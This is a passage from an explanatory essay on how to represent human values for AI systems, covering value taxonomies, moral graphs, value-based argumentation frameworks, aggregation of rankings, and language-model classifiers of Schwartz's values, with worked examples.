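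Scores are also hard to compare between people. In a later step of Osman and d'Inverno's example, the single parents adopt the second meaning of fairness alongside their own, with importances of 0.8 for give and take and 0.7 for the even workload. If Anna did the same, even a rule that satisfied both properties completely would score only 0.75 with her, because the formula divides by the number of properties and not by their total importance. A program would have to express each score as a share of that person's maximum before it could tell which person a rule serves better.

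The framework also has a notation for what one person believes about another's values. Anna may assume that Ben means give and take, and so think his support for the rota is hypocritical. A program that stores her belief next to Ben's own taxonomy can point out the misunderstanding.

### Who decides what the words mean

The users of uHelp wrote only part of the taxonomy. Osman and d'Inverno explain that stakeholders discuss and agree on the abstract concepts, while engineers have to define the properties. Defining the properties is the most consequential step, and it is left to people outside the community.

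Osman and d'Inverno's own formula shows the risk. *A Computational Framework for Human Values* (Osman and d'Inverno, 2024), the conference version of the paper, describes *p1* in words as requests in proportion to offers, but its formula requires the ratio of requests to offers to be greater than 1. Members meet this condition by asking for more help than they offer, which is what the single parents wanted to discourage. The degree of satisfaction also rises with the ratio, so the group that requests the most relative to its offers would be rated the fairest. The error is easy to correct, and the example of Anna and Ben uses the intended meaning. But parents who had agreed on "balanced give and take" would probably not have noticed the error in the formula.

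A taxonomy meant to come from the people concerned may come from their institution instead. The hospital had fixed the four principles before its doctors discussed them, and Osman (2025), in *Value-Aware Multiagent Systems*, writes that fire departments have clear values while recruits arrive with different ones. She suggests that training in simulations could bring the recruits closer to the department's values. A taxonomy supplied by the department would represent the recruits no better than Schwartz's list does, and perhaps worse. Osman and d'Inverno leave open how a group should agree on a taxonomy, though they mention voting and methods for combining many users' rankings.

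### Values drawn from what people write

Listing their values demands a lot of people, and many struggle to put them into words. An alternative is to start from texts. In *Axies* (Liscio, van der Meer and colleagues, 2021), human annotators identify the values in a collection of opinionated texts on one topic, while language-processing software guides them through it.

Six annotators used the method to produce lists of values for two topics, Covid-19 measures and sustainable energy. Two policy experts and 52 crowd workers then judged the lists. Liscio and colleagues conclude that the values were specific to their topic, consistent across annotators and understandable to ordinary users. In a longer paper, Liscio, van der Meer and colleagues (2022) add that these values were more suitable than general ones for labelling texts.

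The consistency is evidence that a list made this way does not depend on who makes it. It does not establish that the writers of the texts would recognise the values as theirs, because annotators can agree with each other and still misread a writer. A list of values also lacks the rankings and properties that a program would need to explain why two people who share a value disagree.

Bednar and Winkler go a step further and put people's statements into an ontology. Their case is a planned telemedicine service in which a general practitioner takes a patient's history online and refers the patient to a specialist whom other doctors have recommended. Participants in the study considered the service from the standpoint of three ethical theories (which look at consequences, character and duties), named the values at stake and proposed design ideas. The researchers then rewrote the answers as facts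 for a knowledge graph, such as:

```
patients    appreciate    high-quality medical service
```

This form records who holds each value, so a query could list what patients appreciate next to what doctors appreciate and show where the two groups differ. The ontology also allows some ambiguity. For example, "security" can be both a value in its own right and a quality that contributes to privacy.

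The participants, however, were 35 students at a business university in Vienna, not patients or doctors, so the facts record what students imagined patients want. The researchers also took the main classes, such as "core value" and "stakeholder", from the literature. When two coders independently converted a sample of the answers, they agreed on 80% of the facts, including those they worded slightly differently. Bednar and Winkler call their results "rudimentary". The study is better evidence that people's statements fit into an ontology than that this ontology represents the people concerned.

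### The taxonomy from Claude conversations

For *Values in the Wild* (2025), Huang, Durmus and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic took 700,000 conversations with its assistant Claude from one week in February 2025. They kept the 308,210 in which the answers depended more on interpretation than on facts. A Claude model then named the values in each conversation, which yielded 3,307 different values in Claude's responses and 2,483 expressed by users. Human reviewers judged that the extracted values fitted the conversations 98.8% of the time.

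The researchers arranged only the AI values into a hierarchy. Software grouped similar labels into 266 clusters, then 26, then five: practical, epistemic (about knowledge), social, protective and personal. The lower levels support the argument that values depend on their setting. Autonomy, for example, appears as "patient autonomy" in healthcare, "team autonomy" at work and "learner autonomy" in education.

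Huang and colleagues write that all of Schwartz's values "seem to have an equivalent" in the taxonomy. For example, they match stimulation with "intellectual curiosity and exploration" and "playfulness and humor", among others. But they stress that practical and epistemic values make up more than half of all the values Claude expressed, while few of the human frameworks they examined include anything like "logical coherence". They suggest that AI systems may need frameworks of their own.

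The match with Schwartz is weak evidence for his theory. Among more than 3,000 labels, we should expect to find some counterpart for each of his values. Intellectual curiosity also seems at least as close to self-direction of thought as to stimulation. And a hierarchy has no opposites, so it can't confirm or contradict the order of values in his circle.

The human values matter more for reasoning about users, but the study has less data on them. To protect privacy, the researchers counted a user's value only if the user stated it explicitly, and 54.9% of the conversations contained none. The most common were authenticity (3.8% of conversations), efficiency (2.6%) and clarity (2.2%). Authenticity came up most often when people wanted marketing content, fiction or material for their careers, so it was probably a quality they wanted in a text rather than a goal in life. The model, not the users,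 chose the labels, and all of them are short English phrases, which Huang and colleagues acknowledge may underrepresent other cultures. The resulting vocabulary describes what people ask of an assistant, and only indirectly what they care about.

### The moral graph

None of these taxonomies includes a way for one value to improve on another. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman propose one in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024). They gather values from a group of users, write each on a "values card", and connect the cards in a moral graph. Each link has three parts: a context, a first card, and a second card that counts as wiser than the first in that context. An invented link for the help app might be:

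```
context:   a neighbour asks for a fourth favour this week
card 1:    keep track of who owes whom
card 2:    notice who is unable to return a favour
```

"Wiser" differs from "more important to me". Anna might live by the first card and still agree that the second is wiser when the neighbour is eighty and ill. If she does, a program has found some common ground with Ben that would not appear in a ranking or a circle of opposites. The link applies only to its context, so she has not agreed to anything about neighbours who are merely lazy.

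But if Anna and Ben each considered their own card wiser, the two links would point in opposite directions. The graph would record their disagreement, and a program would need another rule, such as counting how many people support each link, to choose between the cards.

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman intend the moral graph as a target for training AI models. They fear that models that only follow their operators' intentions will do harmful things on request, and hope that models aligned with the graph will look for solutions that benefit everyone.

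### Comparing users who have different taxonomies

The main objection to all these methods is that they may leave a program unable to compare different users' values. As with Thrift and Frugality, a reasoner can't determine whether Anna's "reciprocity" and Ben's "pulling your weight" are the same value. Osman and d'Inverno themselves hold that even fairness has no universal taxonomy. Schwartz's circle relates any two values on it, whereas a taxonomy links only general values to more specific ones.

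The help app example offers a partial answer. Anna and Ben needed no common categories, because a program could apply both taxonomies to the same two rules and compare the results. Something similar would work for the gallery visitors. If UserA's patriotism were represented by the property "the citadel holds" and UserB's self-preservation by "the soldier survives", the program could work out that only a long fuse satisfies both, without deciding whether self-preservation is a form of security. But somebody has to supply the properties, and "the citadel holds" leaves out the courage that makes UserA proud.

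Another reply is to connect the separate taxonomies to a common upper layer. In *An Ontology for Value Awareness Engineering*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues built an OWL ontology with a core module of general terms, such as agent, norm, value and context, to which developers can attach more specific models. The ontology reuses ValueNet's module for Schwartz's theory. To test it, they encoded Osman and d'Inverno's example taxonomies and calculated the alignment scores automatically.

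In this ontology, a taxonomy is a statement that an agent makes in a context. The ontology can therefore contain both Anna's and Ben's accounts of fairness without contradiction, and one query can retrieve the properties and importances of both. Both accounts can be read in the same way because they use common terms, but those terms do not show whether a node in one means the same as a node in the other.

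A developer could also map each local value to one of Schwartz's categories. Osman and d'Inverno do this in one example, where "equal treatment" comes under both social justice and equality, which in turn belong to universalism. This mapping loses detail. Both meanings of fairness in the help app would plausibly end up under universalism, so Anna and Ben would appear to agree at that level. A program can use the categories to find what two users have in common, but it also has to keep the local values to find where they differ.

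The remaining reply is that people can negotiate what their words mean. Osman proposes software that helps a group agree on its values through argument and negotiation. For instance, Anna and Ben might agree to replace "fairness" with "reciprocity" for one meaning and "shared workload" for the other. They would still prefer different rules, but they could then discuss whether reciprocity or shared workload matters more.

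People may also find it easier to judge cases than to define terms. In a study that Osman describes as under way at the Hospital del Mar, doctors read about patients' conditions before and after a treatment and mark whether it promoted, demoted or did not affect each of the four principles. An algorithm then searches for the formulas that best reproduce their answers. Engineers would then no longer define the properties alone. But if the doctors disagree about what justice requires, a single best-fitting formula would combine their views into one that perhaps none of them holds. A separate formula for each doctor would show where they differ, though each doctor would have to judge many more cases.

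## The case for representing rankings and arguments

Once Anna and Ben have separate words for reciprocity and shared workload, they differ only in how they rank the two. Some researchers in artificial intelligence and law think many disputes about what to do are like this. In their view, people share most values but rank them differently, so a system needs each person's ranking, and a rule for which arguments prevail under it, more than a long catalogue of values.

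*Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks* (Bench-Capon, 2003) gives the example of a debate about taxes. One side wants to raise them to promote equality, and the other wants to lower them to promote enterprise. Each side accepts the other's predictions and regards both equality and enterprise as good. They differ only in which they value more.

In *Value-based Argumentation*, Atkinson and Bench-Capon use the philosopher John Searle's explanation of why such disagreements can be rational. A question of fact has a right answer because there is only one actual world, but many futures are possible, and people with the same information can reasonably want different ones. US Supreme Court judges, for example, hear the same arguments and read the same precedents, yet they split five to four in almost a fifth of their cases.

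### Arguments, attacks and audiences

Bench-Capon starts from the argumentation framework of the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung, which consists of a set of arguments and a record of which ones attack which. In Dung's framework, an attack by an accepted argument always succeeds. Bench-Capon's value-based argumentation framework adds values and audiences, which gives it five parts:

```
AR        a finite set of arguments
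attacks   which argument attacks which
V         a set of values
val       the value that each argument promotes or defends
P         the audiences, each with its own ordering of V
```

An audience can be one person or a group. Its ordering has to be transitive and asymmetric, the two properties that the usual form of OWL does not let an editor declare together. The central definition is:

```
A defeats B for an audience  if and only if
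    A attacks B  and
    the audience does not rank val(B) above val(A)
```

An attack fails when the audience ranks the attacked argument's value higher. It succeeds when both arguments promote the same value or the audience has no preference between the two values. In an example from Atkinson and Bench-Capon, Sarah cannot afford a holiday if she buys a new car. If she prefers the holiday, she can keep her old car and ignore this argument, even though it is true. Jeremy, who loves cars, would cancel the holiday.

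*Aggregation in Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks* (2019) uses the term "defeat graph" for the network that remains once the failed attacks are gone. A program can work out what an audience accepts in four steps:

1. Delete every attack that fails for this audience.
2. Accept every argument that has no attackers left.
3. Discard every argument that an accepted argument defeats.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the remaining arguments until none are left.

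The result is the largest set of arguments that the audience can accept together and defend against all attacks. Each audience has exactly one such set, provided that no loop of attacks consists entirely of arguments for the same value.

### What each visitor accepts

The two visitors' positions on the painting, in the version for Schwartz's theory, amount to two arguments that attack each other:

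| Name | Argument | Value |
|---|---|---|
| *Fuse* | Micca was right to light the fuse, because he was defending his country. | Patriotism |
| *Run* | Micca should have run, because he would have stayed alive. | Self-preservation |

In Dung's framework, this is a deadlock. A person can consistently accept either argument, and nothing in the framework favours one over the other. The visitors' rankings break the deadlock:

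| | UserA | UserB |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking | Patriotism ≻ self-preservation | Self-preservation ≻ patriotism |
| *Run* attacks *Fuse* | Fails | Succeeds |
| *Fuse* attacks *Run* | Succeeds | Fails |
| Accepted | *Fuse* | *Run* |

UserB's ranking comes from the scenario, while UserA's is an assumption that fits UserA's pride in the deed. Given both rankings, a program can explain the disagreement even if both visitors care about both values. The explanation also stays the same whether an editor classifies self-preservation as self-direction or as personal security, a choice that made a large difference to the results from Schwartz's circle.

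Now suppose a guide points out that the explosion also kept many soldiers in the citadel alive. This argument, *Garrison*, attacks *Run*. If an editor decides that *Garrison* and *Run* promote the same value, human life, the attack succeeds for every audience. UserB then has to accept *Garrison*, which nothing attacks, and give up *Run*. Since *Run* was the only argument against *Fuse*, UserB now agrees that Micca was right, without changing any ranking. Bench-Capon thinks people are often persuaded this way, by seeing how a decision advances the values they already hold.

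But UserB might reply that one's own life and other people's lives are different values. If the editor separates them and UserB ranks one's own life higher, the attack fails. UserB can then accept both that the explosion saved lives and that Micca should have run. So a system with rankings still needs categories, and whoever assigns a value to each argument can decide the outcome.

Nobody should be able to reject a fact by ranking some other value above it, so Atkinson and Bench-Capon assign factual arguments the value "truth", which every audience has to rank first. If a historian established that the garrison could have blocked the tunnel in another way, this would defeat *Fuse* for both visitors. Where two factual claims attack each other, like Anna's and Ben's about cameras and crime, each defeats the other for every audience. The framework then leaves the question open, which is sensible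 because no ranking of values can settle how cameras affect crime.

### Arguments that hold under every ranking

People who rank values differently can still be bound to accept some of the same arguments. Bench-Capon, in *Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks* (2002), shows this with a case from legal philosophy. Hal, a diabetic, loses his insulin through no fault of his own. He enters the house of Carla, another diabetic, while she is out, and uses some of hers. There are six arguments about what he may do and what he owes her:

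| | Argument | Value | Attacked by |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | People may use others' property to save their own lives. | Life | *b*, *e* |
| *b* | Hal has to compensate Carla by replacing the insulin. | Property | *c* |
| *c* | Nobody should die because they are too poor to pay compensation. | Life | *d*, *f* |
| *d* | Poverty is no defence against a charge of theft. | Property | *a* |
| *e* | Hal is endangering Carla's life. | Life | *b* |
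| *f* | Nobody may save their own life by endangering another's. | Life | *a* |

If an audience ranks life above property, *b*'s attack on *e* fails, so *e* stands and defeats *a*. With *a* defeated, nothing defeats *d* or *f*. Then *f* defeats *c*, and *b* stands because *c* was its only attacker. The audience accepts *b*, *d*, *e* and *f*.

If an audience ranks property above life, *c*'s attack on *b* fails, so the audience accepts *b*, which defeats both *a* and *e*. It again accepts *d* and *f* and rejects *c*, so the accepted arguments are *b*, *d* and *f*.

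Both audiences therefore accept that Hal has to replace the insulin. Bench-Capon calls such an argument objectively acceptable. He calls *e* subjectively acceptable, because only one of the audiences accepts it. A program that mediates between users could look for objectively acceptable arguments first, since users can agree on them without giving way on their values.

"Objectively" is a strong word here, because an argument's status depends on which other arguments are in the framework. Bench-Capon also considers a version of the case in which Carla is a pharmacist who doesn't need insulin herself. Argument *e* is then removed, and an audience that ranks life first accepts only *a* and *c*, so Hal owes her nothing. Removing one argument can therefore turn an apparent consensus into a conflict of values.

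Finding out what one audience accepts is quick, but checking an argument against every possible ranking can take a very long time, since even Schwartz's ten values have more than 3.6 million orderings. This is seldom a problem in practice, because two values are enough to model many disputes, and researchers tend to choose a few values for each problem. Atkinson and Bench-Capon mention attempts to use Schwartz's list or Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs instead, but find that a very general account often suits a particular problem poorly. Osman and d'Inverno take a similar view.

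A more serious limitation is that the framework records which value an argument promotes but not how much. For an audience that ranks life above property, an argument about a tiny risk to life defeats an argument about the loss of a house. Few people reason like this, so a realistic system would need either to record how much an argument promotes a value or to use rankings that apply only under certain conditions.

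### Legal rules as conditional rankings

Lawyers have long experience with conditional rankings. Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and Lomfeld (2020), in *Modelling Value-oriented Legal Reasoning in LogiKEy*, combine them with an ontology of legal values that Lomfeld, a legal philosopher, derived from statutes, cases and textbooks, mostly Western ones. It has two axes, one from freedom to security and the other from utility to equality, and two principles for each of these four basic values:

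| Basic value | Principles |
|---|---|
| Freedom | Will (individual choice); responsibility |
| Security | Stability of the social order; reliance (trust) |
| Utility | Efficiency (overall welfare); gain (individual benefit) |
| Equality | Fairness (equal opportunity); equity (equal distribution) |

The ontology itself contains no ranking. The rankings come from legal rules, which the researchers interpret as conditional preferences. For example, if there is a pandemic and voluntary measures have failed, health security outweighs freedom of movement. In general, a rule with the conditions *E*₁ and *E*₂ has the form:

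```
if E1 and E2, then B ≻ A
```

The symbol "≻" gets its exact meaning from a logic in which some possible situations are better than others. "Stability ≻ will" means that for every situation that respects will, there is a better one that respects stability. The ontology, the logic and the legal rules are written in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant (a program that checks every step of a proof). Additional tools search automatically for proofs and counterexamples.

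One of their test cases is *Pierson v. Post*, which a New York court decided in 1805. Post was hunting a fox with hounds on public land when Pierson killed it and carried it off. The court found for Pierson, and the formal argument for this runs roughly as follows:

1. The fox was roaming free and was nobody's pet, so Pierson took a wild animal.
2. When someone takes a wild animal, one party's stability outweighs the other party's will, because physical possession makes it clear who owns what.
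3. Post chased the fox, so he intended to have it, and a ruling for him would promote will.
4. Pierson caught the fox, so he possessed it, and a ruling for him would promote stability.
5. The court has to rule for one of them, so it should rule for Pierson.

The software found a proof of this automatically. It also found a proof for Post, after the researchers changed the premises along the lines of the dissenting opinion. In this version, a fox that a professional hunter is chasing isn't roaming free, so the rule for wild animals does not apply. Under a new rule for hunting, efficiency and will together outweigh stability, because hunters rid farmers of foxes.

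The proofs therefore establish only that each ruling follows from its premises, not which premises a court should accept. They also identify where the two sides disagree. A curator could use the same method to check that UserA and UserB each have a coherent position and to find the premise on which they differ.

The encoding also simplifies the ontology by representing each principle as a pair of neighbouring basic values. Efficiency and stability both become the pair of security and utility, so the program can't tell them apart. The rule that wins the case for Post therefore amounts to saying that stability and will on Post's side outweigh stability on Pierson's side, which is not what the dissenting judge meant. Benzmüller and colleagues acknowledge that the two principles coincide and suggest a third axis to separate them.

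They also distinguish value conflict from logical contradiction. In their definition, a situation contains a value conflict if all four basic values apply to the same party at once, as when both will and reliance apply. The program can record this and continue reasoning, whereas an OWL ontology with disjoint attitudes would become inconsistent as soon as someone entered UserA's patriotism. However, the definition covers only conflicts within one party, so the conditional rankings have to represent the conflict between Post's will and Pierson's stability, which the whole case is about.

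Isabelle's logic is far more expressive than OWL, but it lacks OWL's guarantee that a program can decide every question, so a search for a proof may never finish. Benzmüller and colleagues accept this because they do not want computational convenience to limit what they can represent.

### Combining several people's rankings

A museum guide can stop at explaining each visitor's view, but a town council deciding about cameras needs to combine many rankings into one. *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment* (Lera-Leri et al., 2022) proposes a method for combining value systems, which Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues describe as turning agents' preferences into ranked values. The method uses ℓp-regression, a family of rules for finding the number closest to a set of given numbers.

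Suppose that five residents each choose a number from 0 (only freedom matters) to 10 (only security matters), with 5 as an even balance. Their answers are 6, 6, 6, 2 and 0. An ℓp rule picks the number *x* that makes the following sum as small as possible, where *r*₁ to *r*₅ are the answers:

```
|x − r1|^p + |x − r2|^p + ... + |x − r5|^p
```

The designer has to choose *p*, and this choice changes the outcome:

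| Rule | What it minimises | Result | Group ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p* = 1 | The sum of the distances | 6 | Security ≻ freedom |
| *p* = 2 | The sum of the squared distances | 4 | Freedom ≻ security |
| *p* → ∞ | The largest single distance | 3 | Freedom ≻ security |

With *p* = 1, the result is the median, so the three residents who lean slightly towards security prevail. With *p* = 2, it is the mean, and the two residents who care strongly about freedom prevail. As *p* grows, the result approaches the midpoint between the two most extreme answers, however many people gave each one. Choosing between these rules is itself a value judgement, because it means deciding whether a majority with a mild preference should prevail over a minority with a strong one.

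Numbers like these can be compared across residents only if one resident's 6 means the same as another's. Rankings avoid this assumption, but combining them by majority can produce a cycle. If three residents rank security (*S*), freedom (*F*) and equality (*E*) as *S* ≻ *F* ≻ *E*, *F* ≻ *E* ≻ *S* and *E* ≻ *S* ≻ *F*, then two out of three prefer security to freedom, two prefer freedom to equality, and two prefer equality to security. Bench-Capon's audiences must have a transitive ordering, so this group can't serve as an audience, although each of its members can.

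Combining rankings also removes the information that explains a conflict. A system that stored only the group's result of 4 could not tell the residents that three of them favor the opposite side. To do that, it would have to keep the individual rankings and compute the combined one only when a decision requires it.

### Rankings as statements in an ontology

People who favour rankings can still use ontologies. The Value Awareness Engineering ontology by Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues (2024), which can hold Anna's and Ben's taxonomies side by side, can also hold rankings. It has one vocabulary for values, agents (people or programs), norms (rules of behaviour), outcomes (events) and statements. It reuses ValueNet's module for Schwartz's theory, DOLCE's general classes, and the terms for norms, such as permissions, from ODRL, a World Wide Web Consortium standard for rights to use content and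 services.

The statements can record whose ranking it is, which a plain OWL relation between two values cannot. A comparison is a thing in its own right, with one property for the higher-ranked item and another for the lower-ranked one. UserB's ranking could look like this, in simplified notation:

```
Comparison1   is a        value comparison statement
Comparison1   made by     UserB
Comparison1   superior    SelfPreservation
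Comparison1   inferior    Patriotism
Comparison1   context     MiccaInTheTunnel
```

UserA's opposite ranking would be a second statement, and a query could find every pair of users who rank the same two values in opposite orders. The ontology's competency questions cover what statements an agent can make about how norms and outcomes fit values, and what arguments the agent gives for those statements.

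The vocabulary has to work for researchers who disagree about how norms relate to values. In a theory by Montes and Sierra, a norm fits a value if it leads to outcomes that fit the value, so they would judge the help app's offer rule by how the app's members fare under it. Serramia and colleagues instead treat a norm as promoting or demoting values in itself, and look for the set of norms that supports values most within a budget. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues expressed both theories in the ontology.

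Representing these theories is easier than computing with them. The researchers report that OWL, even with the extra rules they use, could not always combine numbers as the theories require. Because of the open-world assumption, it also could not infer that a set of norms is free of conflicts. Arguments are represented only as claims and premises, with no procedure for deciding which prevail. To work out what UserB accepts, a developer would have to export the arguments and rankings to a separate program, such as one that follows Bench-Capon's four steps.

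### Rankings that change with context

All of this assumes that people have rankings stable enough to record. UserB puts self-preservation first when looking at a painting, but might not if soldiers were breaking into UserB's own town. If the order of someone's values depends on the situation, a stored ranking could misrepresent them in their next disagreement.

Research on language models offers a parallel. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dilemmas and Conflicts in LLM Alignment Solvable?*, describe a model's priorities as a graph whose nodes are values and instructions. An arrow from one node to another means that the model favours the first in a given context. A model might put creativity above factual accuracy for a novelist, but do the reverse for a researcher. Even within one context, the arrows can form a loop, with *A* above *B*, *B* above *C*, and *C* above *A*, because a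 model's choices between pairs need not fit a single ranking.

This conceptual paper reports no experiments, so it shows what could happen but not how often. It is also weak evidence about people. Tang and colleagues write that context can reorder people's values too, but the studies they cite for this are about how prompts change language models' priorities.

The usual reply is to attach each ranking to a context. Benzmüller and colleagues already do this, since each of their rules applies only under certain conditions. In another of their cases, *Conti v. ASPCA*, Conti caught a parrot that had escaped from an animal welfare society. The court returned the parrot to the society, even though possession had decided the case of the fox. For domestic animals, the owner's reliance on their property and responsibility for the animal together outweigh the stability that comes with possession. The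 two rulings would contradict each other under a single ranking for all animals, but they are consistent under separate rankings for wild and domestic animals.

Contexts also remove some apparent loops. If Ben puts privacy above safety at home, safety above convenience on the road, and convenience above privacy when shopping online, his preferences form a loop only if someone merges the three settings. But if a loop occurs within a single setting, a program can only report that the person has no consistent ranking or ask them to reconsider.

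Separate rankings for each context require much more data, because a museum guide that knows how UserB ranks two values in wartime has learned little about how UserB ranks them at work. The contexts can also be too narrow. If every choice had its own context, some ranking would fit anything a person did, and none would help predict what they will say next.

Someone also has to decide which context applies, and users may disagree about that too. The argument for Post was about whether a fox chased by a pack of hounds still counts as roaming free, not about whether possession decides who owns a wild animal.

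## The case for relying on trained language models

Linking words to values requires deciding how a general description applies to a particular case, such as whether a fox chased by hounds still counts as roaming free. This problem arises in almost every sentence, and some researchers would leave it to language models trained on large amounts of text. Such a model processes the whole sentence, so it is more likely than a word look-up to distinguish "the course of an election" from a course of study. On this view, a system needs a formal theory of values only for its labels, if at all.

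Even one of ValueNet's builders has explored this approach. In *Do Language Models Understand Morality?*, Bulla, Gangemi and Mongiovì (2024) argue that language models learn abstract and common-sense concepts during general training, so they can detect moral values without labelled examples. They asked Davinci, a model based on GPT-3, whether Reddit comments had moral content and which moral foundations they reflected. A smaller model of the kind used in the 2022 tweet study gave competitive results. Classifiers trained on labelled examples often do badly on unfamiliar kinds of text, but Bulla and colleagues report that theirs also worked well on Reddit communities outside the training data.

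Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Rich, Differently Organized*, use Schwartz's ten values purely as labels. They compare human debates from Chinese debating competitions with AI-generated debates on the same 60 topics. A language model extracts the premises from each speech and gives each argument *a* a score *s* from 0 to 1 for every value *v*. The researchers average the scores over several runs and convert them into shares:

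```
share of v in a = s(v, a) / (sum of the scores of all ten values in a)
```

An argument for the park cameras that scored 0.6 on security, 0.2 on conformity and 0 on everything else would be 75% security and 25% conformity. Averaging these shares over one side's speeches gives a profile of that side, which a program could compare with the other side's without using any axioms. But the shares do not reflect Schwartz's circle of values, so a pure security profile is as different from a pure tradition profile as from a pure self-direction profile, although only self-direction is opposed to security in his theory. Li and colleagues also stress that they measure appeals to values in a text, not the speaker's beliefs.

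### The ValueEval competitions

Much of the evidence on how well models recognise Schwartz's values comes from ValueEval, a series of competitions in which teams run their programs on the same data. The task in 2023 was to identify the values behind arguments, and in 2024 it was to find the nineteen values in single sentences from news articles and political manifestos. For example, the annotation guidelines assign "We need to do more to protect the environment" to universalism (nature).

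The English version of the 2024 data has 74,231 sentences, most of them machine-translated from eight other languages. About half express at least one value, but the values are very unevenly distributed. Societal security occurs in 8% to 9% of sentences and humility in fewer than 0.3%. Systems are usually scored by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each of the nineteen values, so humility counts as much as societal security. The best English entry in 2024 scored about 0.28.

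In *Human Values in a Single Sentence*, Yeste and Rosso compared several methods on these data, using only models that run on a single consumer graphics card. Their main classifier is DeBERTa, a medium-sized language model that they trained further on the labelled sentences. They also tested general-purpose chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which is small by 2026 standards.

| System | Macro-F1 |
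|---|---|
| Best English entry in 2024 | about 0.28 |
| DeBERTa, usual threshold | 0.282 |
| DeBERTa, tuned threshold | 0.315 |
| Three DeBERTa models combined | 0.332 |
| Best single chat model (Gemma 2 9B) | 0.238 |
| Two versions of Gemma combined | 0.277 |

The largest single improvement came from lowering the threshold for assigning a value. DeBERTa gives each value a probability, and the usual threshold is 0.5. Rare values seldom reach it, so the researchers used a threshold of about 0.3, which they chose on separate data. Adding hand-made word lists improved the score by at most 0.005, no more than the variation between training runs. This supports the view that trained models have little need for hand-made links, although ValueNet's triggers are richer than these lists because they include word senses and frames.

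The results for individual values give less support to the idea that models understand context, because DeBERTa did best where a word list would also have the best chance. Its highest F1 scores were 0.58 for universalism (nature) and 0.47 for tradition, which are both rare but have a distinctive vocabulary, such as "climate" or "heritage". Self-direction of action is more common than either, but DeBERTa scored only 0.22 on it because people express it in many different ways. De Giorgis and colleagues assigned UserB's self-preservation to this category.

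The classifiers also share the look-up method's problem with stance. The competition's annotators recorded whether each sentence presents a value as attained or constrained, but Yeste and Rosso merged the two, so a sentence about saving a tradition gets the same label as one about suppressing it. Yeste and Rosso intend their models for studying large collections of text and warn against using them to profile individuals. The models' score of 0.33 is a reason to apply that warning to a museum guide that would use them to infer what UserB values.

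### Schwartz's groups as a filter

If the structure of Schwartz's theory helps a program understand people, it might also help a classifier find the right value. *Do Schwartz Higher-Order Values Help Sentence-Level Human Value Detection?* (Yeste and Rosso, 2026) tests this on the same sentences, using eight overlapping groups of values: the four from Schwartz's two axes, the growth and self-protection halves of the circle, and its personal and social sides. A group counts as present in a sentence if at least one of its values is.

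The researchers compared a classifier that predicts values directly with a two-stage system, whose first model predicts whether a group of values, such as conservation, is present. If it predicts that conservation is absent, the system rejects every value in that group, including conformity, whatever the second model predicts.

However, the filter can only remove labels, so it cannot increase recall. Suppose the direct classifier finds conformity in 60 of the 100 sentences that express it, and the group model recognises conservation in 80% of those 60. The two-stage system finds conformity in only 48. To raise F1, the filter would have to remove enough false labels to make up for this loss.

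In practice, it rarely did. The table gives the best macro-F1 of each system for the values in each group.

| Group | Direct | With group filter |
|---|---|---|
| Growth | 0.286 | 0.271 |
| Self-protection | 0.321 | 0.306 |
| Social focus | 0.330 | 0.326 |
| Personal focus | 0.305 | 0.287 |
| Openness to change | 0.240 | 0.235 |
| Conservation | 0.301 | 0.297 |
| Self-transcendence | 0.302 | 0.307 |
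| Self-enhancement | 0.338 | 0.320 |

The direct classifier was significantly better for growth, self-protection, personal focus and self-enhancement. The filter scored higher only for self-transcendence, by 0.005. Each figure comes from a single training run, and the researchers advise caution about differences below 0.01 to 0.02. The results are still strong evidence that the filter does not reliably help.

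One reason is that the models often failed to recognise the groups themselves. Their average F1 was 0.58 for growth and self-protection but only 0.42 for openness to change and conservation. Yeste and Rosso also tried first filtering out sentences that express no value. During development, the score for growth and self-protection rose from 0.58 to 0.77 on the sentences that passed the filter. It stayed at 0.58 on the full test data because the gain came largely from leaving out many easy negative cases, which made the groups less rare among the remaining sentences.

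Yeste and Rosso conclude that the groups are too unreliable to use as a strict filter but may still provide useful information. For example, a model could treat a low probability of conservation as evidence against conformity without ruling it out, though they did not test such a system.

The experiment also uses the groups in the opposite direction from an ontology. ValueNet's reasoner starts from a value, such as conformity, and infers that it belongs to conservation. This inference cannot remove a correct label. The results are therefore evidence against using Schwartz's groups to find values in text, but they don't show whether the groups help explain a disagreement once a program knows which values the two people hold.

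### Errors between neighbours on the circle

The circle could still help predict which mistakes a model will make. In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) gave language models 1,000 short Russian texts, 100 for each of Schwartz's ten values. The models received the names of the values without definitions and ranked the three that best fitted each text. Across the 20 models with reliable output, the first choice was correct in 68.3% of cases, and the correct value was among the top three in 89.2%. The best model, Gemma-4-26B, ranked the correct value first in 85.9% of cases.

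These scores are much higher than those for ValueEval, but the task is much easier. Each text has one main value out of ten, and the researchers used only texts on which two other language models had agreed. At least one of two human annotators confirmed the label for 95% of the texts, but both confirmed it for only 61%.

Neighbouring values on the circle accounted for 50.9% of the errors. To find out how many to expect by chance, the researchers shuffled each model's wrong answers while keeping the number of errors for each correct value and the frequency of each wrong label. This gave 24.4%. Only 6.4% of the errors were between opposite values, compared with an expected 10.8%. Several errors also went mostly in one direction:

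| Correct value | Model's answer | How often | Reverse error | Typical reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universalism | Benevolence | 29.5% | 2.9% | The model reduces concern for everyone to care for particular people. |
| Stimulation | Hedonism | 18.2% | 14.5% | Signs of pleasure outweigh signs of novelty. |
| Conformity | Security | 16.5% | 1.9% | The model attends to the safety that a rule brings, not to the rule. |
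| Tradition | Conformity | 13.7% | 2.3% | The model treats an inherited custom as obedience. |

An error between neighbours isn't always harmless, because neighbours can belong to different groups. Overall, 55.5% of the errors put a text in the wrong one of the four groups. The models also confused security with power more than four times as often as expected, typically because they mistook protective control for dominance. If a model made this mistake with Anna's argument for cameras, it would put her value under self-enhancement instead of conservation. A program that compared groups would then miss that her value opposes Ben's wish for freedom.

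Such errors don't cancel out across many people either. In the models' answers, the share of openness to change was 4.9 percentage points too high and the share of conservation was 3.0 points too low. A council that used these models to summarise residents' letters would probably underestimate how much the town cares about order and custom.

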